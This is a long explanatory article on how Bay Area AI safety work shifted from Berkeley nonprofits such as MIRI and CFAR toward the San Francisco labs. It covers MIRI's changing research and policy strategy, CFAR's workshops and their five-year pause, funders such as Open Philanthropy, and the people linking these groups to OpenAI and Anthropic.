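# The shift of Bay Area AI safety work from Berkeley nonprofits to San Francisco labs

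## What was the Berkeley AI safety scene, and how was it tied to the San Francisco labs?

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing grave harm, which for many in the field includes human extinction. In the 2010s, AI safety work in the San Francisco Bay Area centred on a few small nonprofits in Berkeley, a university town about 45 minutes from San Francisco. During the 2020s, much of the field's hiring and prestige went to safety teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers of frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) with headquarters in San Francisco. Google DeepMind also employs safety researchers but is based mainly in London.

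The two most important groups in Berkeley's early AI safety scene were the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which did mathematical research, and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran workshops on reasoning. MIRI has since prioritized policy and public communication over research, and CFAR became largely inactive after 2020. But AI safety work continued in Berkeley, where Redwood Research, METR and FAR.AI, newer research and evaluation nonprofits, became prominent in the same years.

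### An institute, a website and a workshop

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded MIRI in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, under the name Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. At first they wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided this was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, now called alignment.

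The institute moved from the Atlanta area to the Bay Area in February 2005, according to the volunteer-compiled *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In an announcement quoted on the Alignment Forum's wiki page *The SF Bay Area*, the staff said they hoped to stay in better contact with donors and find new colleagues. Donor support soon followed. That winter the investor Peter Thiel led a drive that matched gifts up to $100,000, and in February 2006 he joined the advisory board. He, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the institute then started a yearly conference that regularly drew more than 800 people, according to MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page. The announcement had referred to Silicon Valley, but by 2011 the institute was working out of four apartments in downtown Berkeley.

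At the end of 2012 the institute sold the conference, and in January 2013 it renamed itself MIRI and devoted itself to research. It worked mainly on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system that is part of the world to reason, make decisions and have goals.

LessWrong, the website at the centre of the scene, began as a way to find people who could do this research. In the early 2000s Yudkowsky ran a mailing list whose members' reasoning exasperated him, and working alone on AI safety, he made less progress than he wanted. According to the Alignment Forum's *History of Less Wrong*, he then turned to teaching the reasoning skills he thought the research required, hoping to create a culture that would keep producing researchers. From November 2006 he wrote essays on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. In early 2009 (accounts differ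 on whether it was February or March), he used those essays to start LessWrong, a community blog on how to think more accurately. The network that formed around the site and his writing became known as the rationalist community, and at first it was not based in any one city.

CFAR also grew out of MIRI. Yudkowsky had found that people struggled to think clearly about AI risk, and in 2011 Anna Salamon, who had worked at MIRI since 2008, volunteered to work on the problem. Rice and Naik's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* lists a week-long "minicamp" and a longer "boot camp" that year and, by 2014, nine main workshops in a year, most with around 32 participants. Instructors taught techniques such as goal factoring (listing the goals an action serves, then looking for better ways to achieve each one) and double crux, in which two people who disagree look for a question whose answer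 would change both their minds.

### How one led to the next

MIRI hired a few people who had started as readers and then been picked out at workshops. From 2009 it invited outsiders to spend several weeks with it as visiting fellows, many of whom had first come across the institute through LessWrong. *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long fan fiction that Yudkowsky began in 2010, was a first point of contact for at least four of MIRI's major donors in 2013.

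*Case Studies Highlighting CFAR's Impact on Existential Risk* (CFAR, 2017) is the best source for the later links, with accounts of individual CFAR alumni. MIRI had six research fellows at the time, and most of its staff had been to a CFAR workshop. Benya Fallenstein, its first major research hire after the turn to research, had balked at leaving her PhD programme for reasons she could not put into words. After a workshop in July 2013, she talked to a CFAR staff member, worked out what was bothering her and found that she could fix it. She later asked MIRI about Nate Soares, a visitor to one of its research workshops, who joined in 2014 and became executive director in 2015. Jessica Taylor arrived at a workshop in January 2015 planning to do machine learning at Google and left planning to join MIRI. Scott Garrabrant was choosing between MIRI and a postdoctoral post when he attended a three-week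 summer programme that CFAR ran and MIRI paid for. He finished his doctorate in five months, joined MIRI and did most of the work on logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them.

CFAR had a reason to tell these stories well, because its largest funder had said six months earlier that it would look for published evidence of alumni changing their plans when deciding whether to renew its support. But the alumni's own guesses are modest, which makes them easier to believe. Garrabrant thought that without the programme he would most likely have joined MIRI half a year later. Taylor put the chance that she would never have joined at between 10% and 50%. Patrick LaVictoire, another research fellow, thought CFAR had raised his chance of working at MIRI from about 30% to about 60%. All of them already knew of MIRI or the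 community around it. The workshops seem mostly to have sped up decisions people were already close to making, which mattered a lot on a team of six. Soares believed that if any one researcher had not come, MIRI would most likely have had a smaller team instead of hiring someone else.

By July 2017 CFAR counted 909 workshop alumni, most of whom went on to work outside AI research. One who did go into the field, Victoria Krakovna, joined DeepMind's safety team, so the workshops were already supplying people to a lab as well as to MIRI.

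Around 2013 many of LessWrong's core members stopped posting, partly because the Berkeley scene had grown and so much now happened in person in the Bay Area. Activity fell so low in 2015 and 2016 that some declared the site dead. Oliver Habryka's team relaunched it in 2017 with full-time developers for the first time, according to *A Brief History of LessWrong*. In 2021, according to the EA Forum, the team became Lightcone Infrastructure, with wider aims than running a website. LessWrong, which had started in 2009 without a Berkeley organisation behind it, now had one.

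### Who paid

Much of the money came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. GiveWell, a charity evaluator close to the movement, moved from New York to San Francisco in February 2013. With Good Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, it set up the Open Philanthropy Project, and MIRI announced its first grant from the project in 2016 (MIRI 2016). Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, became the most important funder of MIRI and CFAR.

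In 2016 Open Philanthropy awarded CFAR $1,035,000 over two years, although it wrote that CFAR's management and operations fell below the standard it normally expected. It wanted CFAR to bring in people who might go on to work on the risks of advanced AI. But it worried that CFAR would mostly attract people with no background in machine learning, and after evaluating MIRI it had substantially lowered its estimate of the value of MIRI's recruiting.

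Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 that year despite "strong reservations" about its research. In 2017 it raised its support to $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget, after a machine learning researcher whom the field regards as outstanding wrote a very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy's staff remained sceptical on balance, but they now thought the research had a real chance of proving extremely valuable, largely because nobody else was doing anything like it. Good Ventures' records list a further two-year grant of $2,652,500, and in 2020 MIRI received $7.7 million over two years, its largest grant up to then. In February 2020, however, Open Philanthropy ended its support for CFAR with an exit grant of $375,000.

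The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly from Skype co-creator Jaan Tallinn, was the other regular source of funding. It gave CFAR $260,000 over two rounds in 2019, and had given LessWrong more than $1.5 million by June 2022, according to EA Forum.

### Two companies across the bay

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others launched OpenAI in San Francisco in December 2015 as a nonprofit meant to build advanced AI for everyone's benefit. Dario Amodei, formerly OpenAI's vice president of research, founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela Amodei and a group of colleagues who had left OpenAI with them. They presented it from the start as a company built around safety.

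People in the Berkeley scene sometimes claim, with pride or with regret, that their ideas helped bring these companies about. The most direct evidence is a February 2023 tweet in which Altman said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in artificial general intelligence and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was needling a critic, and one tweet is weak evidence about an event seven years earlier, but he was one of the company's founders.

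A 2015 conference may also connect the Berkeley scene to OpenAI. Four of the five founders of the Future of Life Institute, a Boston-area group that works on existential risk, were CFAR alumni, including Tallinn and Krakovna. In January 2015 the institute brought leading AI researchers and safety researchers together in Puerto Rico, and Musk then gave $10 million for safety research. By the end of the year he was a co-founder of OpenAI. Krakovna guessed that without the rationalist community the institute would probably not have been founded in the same form, and that the conference might not have happened. Her guess supports a link between the community and Musk's grant. The link from the grant to OpenAI is inferred from the order of events and from Musk's evident worry about AI, which he could have picked up elsewhere.

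Anthropic's ties to the Berkeley scene are personal and financial. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, corresponded with Tallinn about whether MIRI deserved support, and Dario Amodei joined their first phone call. In 2021 Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million. Karnofsky went on to head Open Philanthropy, which in 2017 gave OpenAI $30 million over three years and received a board seat, which he filled. Open Philanthropy's grant to MIRI that year, also over three years, was one-eighth as large.

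Berkeley's AI safety scene and the labs were connected, since the labs' founders knew the arguments about AI risk early and some of the same people funded both. But this is weak evidence that the labs would not have existed without Berkeley. One reader commenting on a 2022 guide to the area pointed out that Google, Stanford and the University of California had made the Bay Area a centre of AI research anyway. Another replied that they expected it would have become the main AI hub even if MIRI had never come.

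### The bay in the summer of 2022

That guide is the best comparison of the two cities from a known date. ES and Vaidehi, who belonged to the EA group on the Berkeley side, wrote it for newcomers. It described Berkeley as the place for technical alignment work. The city had MIRI, CFAR, Lightcone, Redwood Research and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a University of California group that the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded in 2016. According to the guide, rationalists and effective altruists overlapped in Berkeley more than in any other EA community, and the mood could be "doom-y". San Francisco's scene was "overlapping but distinct", with fewer rationalists, fewer people focused on AI and more professionals from other fields. Open Philanthropy, GiveWell, OpenAI and Anthropic all had offices in San Francisco.

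Daily life in the Berkeley scene centered on two shared offices downtown. About 140 people had access to Lightcone's office, and about 40 worked there in a given week. Redwood, which had a team of about 30, ran the other, Constellation, and lent desks to staff from MIRI, Open Philanthropy and several smaller groups. Neither office was easy to get into, and ES and Vaidehi warned that applicants might never learn why they were rejected.

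A guide for EA visitors is a poor source on how many people worked where. ES and Vaidehi knew Berkeley best, and they listed OpenAI and Anthropic in a single sentence without saying how many safety researchers either employed. The guide is therefore reliable on where people met but much less so on where they worked. By the summer of 2022, those could already have been different places.

That possibility is the trouble with the phrase "the scene moved to San Francisco". It can mean at least four things:

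- People changed jobs. A researcher left MIRI, say, and joined Anthropic. Staff lists and career histories can show whether this happened often.
- Newcomers chose differently. Someone finishing a doctorate in 2023 went straight to a lab where an earlier graduate might have gone to MIRI. Nobody left anything, so a count of departures would miss it entirely, and the Berkeley groups could lose their place in the field without losing a single employee.
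- Gatherings changed place. Workshops, offices and parties could shift across the bay, or stay in Berkeley while more and more of the guests worked in San Francisco.
- Esteem changed hands. Researchers could come to see a post at a lab as the best one in the field, and take their cues about which problems matter from the people who held such posts, even if everybody kept the same desk and the same house. This is the hardest of the four to measure, since most of the evidence is what people say about one another.

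## Why did MIRI give up most of its technical research?

MIRI is a good first case for testing those four meanings because its leaders explained most of their changes of plan in public. In 2013 it was a research institute that had just sold its conference. By the end of 2024 it was mainly campaigning for an international halt to AI development, and did only a little alignment research. In between, its leaders lost faith in their main line of research and spent about two years without a replacement.

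Most of the evidence comes from MIRI itself. It is adequate for dates and money but weaker for motives, because few organisations would readily say that their staff had found better places to work.

### From mathematics to code

MIRI published its first research agenda, on agent foundations, in 2014. Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, explained that the goal of this work was what he called deconfusion, which means reaching the point where you can think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. MIRI did not expect the work to tell engineers how to build a safe system. His example was infinity. At ten he was confused about what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation, and so were the best mathematicians of 1700. Later mathematicians found coherent concepts that students can now learn. Soares thought that people were still as confused about "optimization",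 or "aiming" a machine at a goal, as mathematicians had been about infinity in 1700, and that developers would need better concepts before they built AI smarter than people.

In 2017, which it later called a "big transitional year", MIRI began a second research programme alongside agent foundations, as it announced in *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017). Agent foundations had needed an unusual sort of mathematician, and MIRI had never found many. The new programme needed engineers to write software to test the researchers' ideas, much of it in Haskell, a programming language with roots in mathematical logic. MIRI aimed to hire ten research staff over 2018 and 2019, and recruited Edward Kmett, a prolific Haskell developer.

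The most ambitious part of the programme was a search for an alternative to gradient descent, the procedure that trains modern neural networks by repeatedly adjusting their internal numbers to improve the results. Networks trained this way work, but it is hard to understand how, and Soares expected that a very capable system built on the same principles would be too opaque to align. MIRI wanted a method that was just as widely applicable but that people could understand from the start. Soares admitted that it would not be able to classify cat pictures any time soon. But Fallenstein had begun a precursor to this work about three years earlier, it had kept producing new ideas, and Soares wrote that none of them expected it to end soon.

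In the same post he explained that most results would now stay inside MIRI unless someone decided to release them. MIRI was afraid of helping other people build powerful AI faster, and Soares used two comparisons to show why it could not rule this out. Interval arithmetic uses a lower and an upper bound in place of a single number, so that you always know how large your error might be. Publishing it would not speed up anyone's neural network. Probability theory cannot classify pictures by itself either, yet it was central to how people discovered machine learning. Nobody could say in advance which of the two a theory of alignment would resemble. The researchers had also noticed that they thought more freely in private, where they did not have to ask whether each idea was safe to share.

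Soares also listed the drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, would hear less from researchers elsewhere, and would give donors less to judge it by. He expected MIRI to suffer most of these drawbacks in full. Another became clear only later, when the programme failed and nobody outside MIRI could explain why.

He was equally firm that MIRI was not doing outreach. He thought most work motivated by concern about AI safety was already an attempt to influence somebody, so MIRI should work directly on the problem. He named Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, as one outsider doing the same.

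### "Largely failed"

At the end of 2019, MIRI reported steady progress on the new programme but disappointment with the concrete results. A year later, it gave up the programme. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the theory behind it was wrong.

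He said MIRI stopped because the work was moving too slowly. MIRI believed that alignment research had to be finished before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most kinds of thinking. If a project was too slow to meet that deadline, MIRI thought it was better to drop it and try something with a real chance.

MIRI continued its agent foundations research, and named a new mathematical framework for describing agents, by Garrabrant, among its most interesting public work of 2020. It also remained unconvinced by the labs' methods. Its research leaders were still pessimistic about most of the alignment proposals they had seen, and they expected that whatever they tried next would look unlike the popular approaches. Some staff left, while others stayed to see whether they could rescue the 2017 work or moved to different experiments. In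 its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020), MIRI said it was "scaling back" and looking for "new angles of attack".

Money was not an obvious reason. That year MIRI had received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from others. It felt secure enough to skip its winter fundraiser. Its team was also the largest it would be between 2019 and 2024.

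### A campus in the woods

MIRI had left its Berkeley office in March 2020, when the pandemic began, and many of its researchers spent the year living and working together in the countryside. They liked it, and thought they were getting feedback faster and dropping weak ideas sooner. MIRI considered the decision to abandon the 2017 programme the biggest result. Staff were also unhappy with the Bay Area's housing crisis and parts of its culture. In a LessWrong discussion, *The Rationalist Community's Location Problem*, a MIRI employee warned people not to choose where to live on the assumption that MIRI would stay, because it was very seriously considering moving to another country, most likely Canada, or another part of the United States.

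In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote in *MIRI location optimization (and related topics) discussion* that MIRI would very probably move. He and his colleagues had spent hundreds of hours looking for a quiet site of at least 20 acres, close to nature but within a drive of a city, where researchers could go for long walks and MIRI could put up buildings. Their two favourites were a forest property near Bellingham, Washington, a town of 90,000 people between Seattle and Vancouver, and a site near Peekskill, a town of 24,000 on the Hudson River, a little over an hour by train from New York. Bensinger thought MIRI was about equally likely to choose a place like these or to give up on the campus and move to ordinary offices somewhere like Reno, Nevada.

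Readers objected that MIRI would struggle to hire. One, an Open Philanthropy employee speaking personally, thought both sites were too far from major cities. Another pointed out that many recruits would have partners who also needed jobs.

Seven weeks later MIRI called off the move. Blake Borgeson, the board member who had led the search, wrote in an update to Bensinger's post that MIRI would stay in the Bay Area unless a new reason to move came up. Bellingham now seemed isolated and dark in winter, and the area around Peekskill had some of the highest rates of Lyme disease in the country. But the main reason was the December 2020 verdict. MIRI no longer knew what kind of organisation it would be in two or five years, so it did not want to pay for a move based on a guess. He added that over the next year MIRI would put less emphasis on working from Berkeley, and that some staff would probably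 live elsewhere.

The only relocation MIRI seriously considered in these years was out of the Bay Area. Its published list of more than two dozen candidate locations did not include San Francisco.

### Two years without a plan

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for something better to do. When a reader on LessWrong asked about its plan for solving alignment, a staff member answered that it did not currently have one. Instead, MIRI's policy was to make sure that any idea with "a tiny scrap of hope" got funded, at MIRI or anywhere else. It would have put the whole organisation behind any idea that showed a significant amount of hope, but none did.

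Meanwhile Soares and Yudkowsky wrote up their bleak views at length and debated them with other researchers in published dialogues. Late in 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way out "through hard work alone". MIRI still wanted people who could come up with new approaches, or lead large projects without much supervision, but it found both rare. It often suggested that researchers and engineers who did not obviously fit its work apply to Redwood Research, and it helped set up a shared workspace for Redwood and similar groups.

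Soares later wrote that morale had been low in these years and that he had not seen many hopeful paths. Duleba (2023) quoted him in *Announcing MIRI's new CEO and leadership team*, which marked the end of this period.

### Governments start to listen

MIRI's audience changed in 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT and then GPT-4, which impressed some at MIRI more than they had expected and made them more pessimistic about how much time was left. Ordinary people could also now try the technology for themselves. In February Yudkowsky gave a gloomy interview to the podcast Bankless. In March he wrote an article for TIME calling for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs, which states would have to be willing to enforce by bombing a rogue data centre. The article was the most visited page on TIME's site for a week. Gretta Duleba, MIRI's new communications manager, later called the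 wording about airstrikes a mistake, because MIRI had not foreseen how people would take it.

MIRI was surprised by how reasonably most non-specialists responded to the argument. Its staff were used to people in technology dismissing it, and decided they had generalised too much from that. For years many at MIRI had also believed that talking about how powerful AI could become would only encourage people to build it faster, as one of them wrote in the discussion under Duleba's announcement.

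Prominent scientists were speaking up as well, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Malo Bourgon, a long-serving MIRI manager, attended a US Senate forum on AI, which the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking everyone for their probability of doomsday.

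By then Bourgon was running MIRI. He had taken over from Soares on a trial basis in February 2023 and formally in June, and Soares became president. In October, MIRI announced the change and said that technical research was no longer its top priority. Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky disagreed about which research was worth doing, so the board gave each of them his own research budget.

In January 2024 Bourgon published the new strategy in full, and put policy and communications ahead of research. His reasoning comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

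1. AI smarter than humans may arrive soon. Late in 2023 MIRI polled most of its researchers, and their median guess for AGI was nine years away. In MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), its staff wrote that they could not comfortably rule out the next year or two.
2. If anyone builds it with today's level of understanding, the result will very likely be human extinction.
3. Researchers, at MIRI or anywhere else, will not learn how to align such a system in time.
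4. Governments might now agree to stop its development. Until recently, MIRI had thought this less likely than a technical solution.
5. MIRI should therefore work for an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understand it far better. If politicians will not go that far, they should at least build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a project, or the whole field, later on.

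MIRI had believed something close to the first three premises since 2020. The fourth was new, and it explains why the turn came in 2023 rather than two years earlier. Bourgon wrote that policy work seemed very unlikely to succeed, but that every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to. Accepting the argument therefore takes little faith in politicians, but it does take MIRI's degree of pessimism about alignment research, which most people doing that research do not share.

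### The end of the Agent Foundations team

MIRI kept its agent foundations research after the verdict of 2020, but gave it up soon after adopting the new strategy. In its June 2024 newsletter, MIRI announced that the Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month to continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team and acted as its sponsors, had become steadily more doubtful that its kind of work would produce significant results in time. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a different focus, or keeping it as an independent group under MIRI's legal and financial umbrella with its own earmarked donations, but decided that it made more sense to part.

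### Objections, and MIRI's answers

Lisa Thiergart, who had joined MIRI in 2023 as its research manager, disagreed with part of the January 2024 strategy, and Bourgon printed her dissent as a footnote to it. She agreed that a push on communications and policy could help in the short term. After that, she thought, MIRI should keep a substantial focus on research, which was what it did best, and hire more people to run experiments. She believed that governments' scientific advisers and decision-makers at the labs lacked strong technical arguments, that regulators did not yet know what to measure, and that MIRI could help with both. She also expected more from persuading the labs than from hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

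Bourgon's reasons were that he had less hope of a technical solution in time and that MIRI's public communication had gone better than expected. MIRI partly did what Thiergart wanted. By mid-2024 it had a technical governance team doing research in support of regulation, which was sending comments to the US standards agency on how to manage AI risk and to four senators on their proposed framework. This work did not include the experiments she had asked for.

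A reader on the EA Forum predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would only put people off technical research.

The sharpest criticism followed the news about the Agent Foundations team. One LessWrong reader argued that a pause in AI development is only useful if somebody uses the time, and asked why MIRI would stop sponsoring research on problems that it believed people had to solve. Another saw little sense in delaying AI by a year if nobody made progress on alignment during that year.

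Bensinger replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and was open to more, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep paying for it, though he was glad the work existed. According to a footnote to Bourgon's strategy, Soares and Yudkowsky did not think humanity should attempt alignment at all at its present level of intelligence. They wanted to use a pause to make people smarter, for example by copying human minds into computers, and leave alignment to those smarter people.

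The first reader had anticipated this, arguing that even if MIRI planned to wait for cleverer successors, it would want to hand them as much earlier work as possible. That is a good point, and Bensinger did not address it. The cost would have been small for an organisation that expected to end the year with $16 million in reserve. The remaining reasons are MIRI's judgement that this particular theory was not worth its attention and the awkwardness of employing researchers whose leaders had stopped believing in their work. Another commenter had drafted an open letter against the decision but changed their mind after talking to the team, concluding that the researchers would be better off raising their own money and setting their own agenda than staying at an organisation with no hope for their work.

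When MIRI asked for donations at the end of 2025, a reader of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* on the EA Forum asked which of its past projects had succeeded. Duncan Sabien, who worked at MIRI and was giving his own opinion, called the Agent Foundations team a "slam dunk" whose ideas had become basic to discussions of agency in AI. He thought the big research push that MIRI gave up had been the right bet but had produced "(essentially) nothing". MIRI had parted with the Agent Foundations research too. Sabien judged that research by whether its ideas were useful, while Soares and Yudkowsky were asking whether the ideas would arrive in time.

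### Who paid for the change

MIRI did not shrink much when it stopped doing most of its research. Its yearly spending from 2019 to 2024 stayed between $5.4 million and $7.7 million, and it has since grown. These are the years for which MIRI (2024) and MIRI (2025) give individual figures:

| Year | Spending | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $7.7M, the highest of 2019–2024 | Engineering-heavy research; moving staff during the pandemic |
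| 2022 | $5.4M, the lowest | Looking for a new strategy |
| 2024 | $5.6M (projected) | Building the communications and governance teams |
| 2025 | About $7.1M | Publishing and promoting a book; governance research |
| 2026 | About $8M (median projection) | Expanding both teams |

The 2026 budget set aside $3.2 million for outreach, $2.6 million for operations and $2.3 million for research. The research figure includes most of the governance work, so alignment gets only part of the $2.3 million.

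MIRI had run for several years on gifts from 2020 and 2021. By late 2024 it was worried that donors who had paid for alignment research might not pay for campaigning. In December 2025 it held its first fundraiser in six years. It expected to finish the year with $10 million and wanted $16 million, enough for two years, so it set a goal of $6 million. About 350 donors gave $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added $1.6 million in matching money, for a total of $3.4 million. Returning donors gave 62% of the individual donations, so a good part of MIRI's earlier donor base had stayed.

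In June 2026, MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* reported $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune is behind Good Ventures. Together with the fundraiser, these gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. Because two donors gave almost four-fifths of the new money, the total is a poor measure of how widely the new strategy appeals.

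### What MIRI does now

MIRI's best-known product is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares whose title states its argument. Published in September 2025, it reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, and its endorsers included Bengio, the economist Ben Bernanke, Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon. Some reviewers called it essential reading and others dismissed it. MIRI spent far more on producing and promoting the book than it earned from it. Several members of Congress told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking, though MIRI said it was too early to tell whether this would lead to action.

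At the end of 2025 the communications team had about seven full-time staff, counting the book's two authors. The governance team works out how a halt could function: whether anyone could monitor the computing power that frontier AI needs, how to check that chips are being used as agreed, and what a treaty would say. It published a draft treaty alongside the book and later a fuller draft agreement. It also took part in the working groups on the European Union's code of practice for AI. Late in 2025 Bourgon testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons, and one of the team's researchers spoke to the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers about verification. In 2026 MIRI started AI StopWatch, a news and analysis channel, and issued policy memos, including one that collects Chinese statements in favour of international cooperation on AI.

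Soares does much of MIRI's public speaking. In October 2026, Gioino's *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* reported that Soares thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left. According to Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement*, he wants governments to stop companies from training general-purpose AI but let them continue with narrow systems, such as those for cancer research or self-driving cars.

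In its 2025 account of its activities, MIRI calls the amount of alignment research it still does in-house "small".

### Did the labs draw the research away?

The evidence suggests that MIRI gave up the research on its own judgement. Soares declared the main programme a failure in December 2020, before Amodei and his colleagues had founded Anthropic. MIRI had money then, and more staff than in any later year for which it has compared the numbers. The leaders who stopped the research had designed it themselves, and they stayed at MIRI. The Agent Foundations team left because its sponsors had lost confidence in the work, and its members set out to continue it on their own.

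The labs influenced the decision indirectly. Their rapid progress seemed to leave too little time for MIRI's research, and ChatGPT drew enough public interest in AI to make a campaign seem worthwhile.

The labs may also have drawn researchers away from MIRI, which MIRI's statements would not show. MIRI did not say where the staff who left in 2020 went. Evan Hubinger, a MIRI researcher that year, now works at Anthropic. But he was already studying how to align systems built with current methods, which MIRI's leaders doubted would work, so the labs were a natural place for him whatever MIRI did. People who never joined MIRI are harder to trace. In 2021 and 2022 MIRI would have reorganised itself around anyone who brought it a promising enough idea. By then a young researcher with such an idea could also take it to OpenAI or Anthropic, and MIRI's records would not show that choice.

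## What happened to CFAR's workshops and to the community's offices and events?

CFAR stopped holding workshops in 2020, just as MIRI was scaling back. Several of MIRI's researchers had come to it through those workshops. In 2021 Lightcone, the team that runs LessWrong, opened a large shared office in Berkeley, but closed it less than two years later. Most of the places that followed are also in Berkeley, though the biggest now helps the San Francisco labs train newcomers.

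### How a workshop recruited people

CFAR taught mostly in retreats of four and a half days. Participants arrived on a Wednesday evening, usually shared rooms in a large house where the instructors also stayed, and left on Sunday night or Monday morning. Besides goal factoring and double crux, they learned to make trigger-action plans, which means deciding in advance to do one thing when another happens. They also practised consulting their "inner simulator", for example by imagining that a plan had failed and noticing whether they felt surprised.

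Anna Salamon, CFAR's co-founder and executive director, thinks the length of the retreat mattered. Guests took about two days to get used to a houseful of strangers, which left two and a half days for unusually frank conversation. She argues that people let themselves think certain thoughts only when their company seems open to those thoughts. By the end, many guests could, at least briefly, consider changing things they had taken for granted, including their careers.

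This made the workshops good at recruiting. People who had read about AI risk alone, with no friends who took it seriously, spent several days with others who had built their lives around it. The staff also watched for promising guests. Salamon wrote in her 2025 year-end appeal to donors that she had been scared about AI risk all the time in those years, and had come to the workshops partly to "make progress" on it. She most wanted to invite back mathematicians and computer scientists whose thinking was somewhat like MIRI's. She also valued people who might donate, organise other alumni or spread the community's ideas.

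CFAR ran about sixty retreats of four days or more between 2012 and 2020. By CFAR's own count, about 1,900 guests have attended its longer programmes, with repeat guests counted each time. A workshop cost $3,900. Salamon believes effective altruists minded the price less because they had heard that a workshop would make them better at doing good.

Fees did not cover all of CFAR's costs, and a large majority of its donations came from people worried about AI. They gave mainly because CFAR found recruits for MIRI and, to a lesser extent, other AI safety groups, so CFAR's income depended on donors continuing to value those recruits. By the end of 2020, its largest funder had left and MIRI was no longer expanding.

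### Five quiet years

Open Philanthropy made its exit grant in February 2020, and within weeks the pandemic made it impossible to put dozens of strangers in one house. Either might have stopped the workshops for a year or two, but they poorly explain a gap that lasted until 2025. In autumn 2022 CFAR ran four free workshops in the Czech Republic. Davis Kingsley (2025), in *June 2025 Experimental Mini-Workshop* and a companion note, described these as CFAR's first regular workshops since the lockdowns. CFAR then ran nothing like a workshop until the summer of 2025.

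The better explanation is that Salamon had stopped believing in what CFAR was doing. In 2020 she concluded that both CFAR and her recruiting for MIRI relied too much on getting many people to share one account of the world, as a political party does. She came to think this was useless in predictable ways. She now thinks nobody should make large sacrifices for a project unless they can see for themselves whether it is working.

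Her example is chess. If you play the moves that seem good to you, your opponent's replies show you what was wrong with your reasoning. You learn less by playing the moves a friend recommends. Guests who changed their habits because CFAR said it would somehow help with AI risk were like the player following a friend's advice, and the result they hoped for was years away. Salamon also feared that people who practised this kind of deference might later defer to someone running a cult, and wrote that she was speaking from experience.

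The staff had suffered too. Many had worked more than 60 hours a week, and Salamon compared the effect on them and their working relationships to what happens to travelling bands, who do intense, personal work on the road, often while exhausted, because the show has to go on.

All this is one person's account of how she changed her mind, written while she was asking for money. But it is an odd way to raise money, since she tells former donors that their main reason for giving was a bad one.

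### The new workshops

CFAR started again on a small scale. In June 2025, Arbor Summer Camp, a gathering with many unrelated sessions, was looking for teachers, and Kingsley offered some classes. Other instructors joined him, and the classes grew into a "mini-workshop". CFAR then held a full pilot workshop in California in November 2025 and scheduled another near Austin, Texas, for January 2026.

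Someone who attended a CFAR workshop in 2018 would recognise the format and about two-thirds of the classes. Most of the new material is about noticing how your mind already works before you try to improve it. On the last full day of the November workshop, participants spent three and a half hours on an exercise called Questing. They worked in the roles of "hero", who chose what to work on, and "sidekick", who helped as the hero directed, and switched roughly every ten minutes. Participants rated it above every other activity. Similar exercises in the past had left many people feeling hurried or attacked.

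CFAR changed more in its staffing and its aims:

- All instructors now work very part-time and earn an hourly wage, where most teaching used to fall to full-time staff. Salamon thinks this is healthier for them. It also makes it easier to ask whether CFAR should close, because nobody's livelihood depends on the answer.
- CFAR no longer tries to recruit people into AI safety, or to persuade them to take a particular line on AI policy.
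- Salamon now calls it "a" Center for Applied Rationality, because she does not want it to be the one official home of the subject.
- Fees run from $2,000 to $5,000 depending on income. The old price of $3,900 would be about $5,500 in today's money, so even the top rate is lower in real terms.

When CFAR announced that it was restarting its workshops, Duncan Sabien, its former curriculum director, commented that he would strongly discourage his friends and family from going. He said that in his time there some staff had not reliably put participants' interests first, and had pursued aims they did not always disclose. He thought this had caused no problem for more than 95% of participants, but he did not trust the people concerned to have changed. He gave no specific incidents when a reader asked for them, so outsiders have to decide how far to trust him. Part of the charge matches Salamon's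 own account, in which she was at the workshops because of AI risk as well as for the guests. She says the November workshop was free of the problem. Two other former instructors publicly welcomed the restart.

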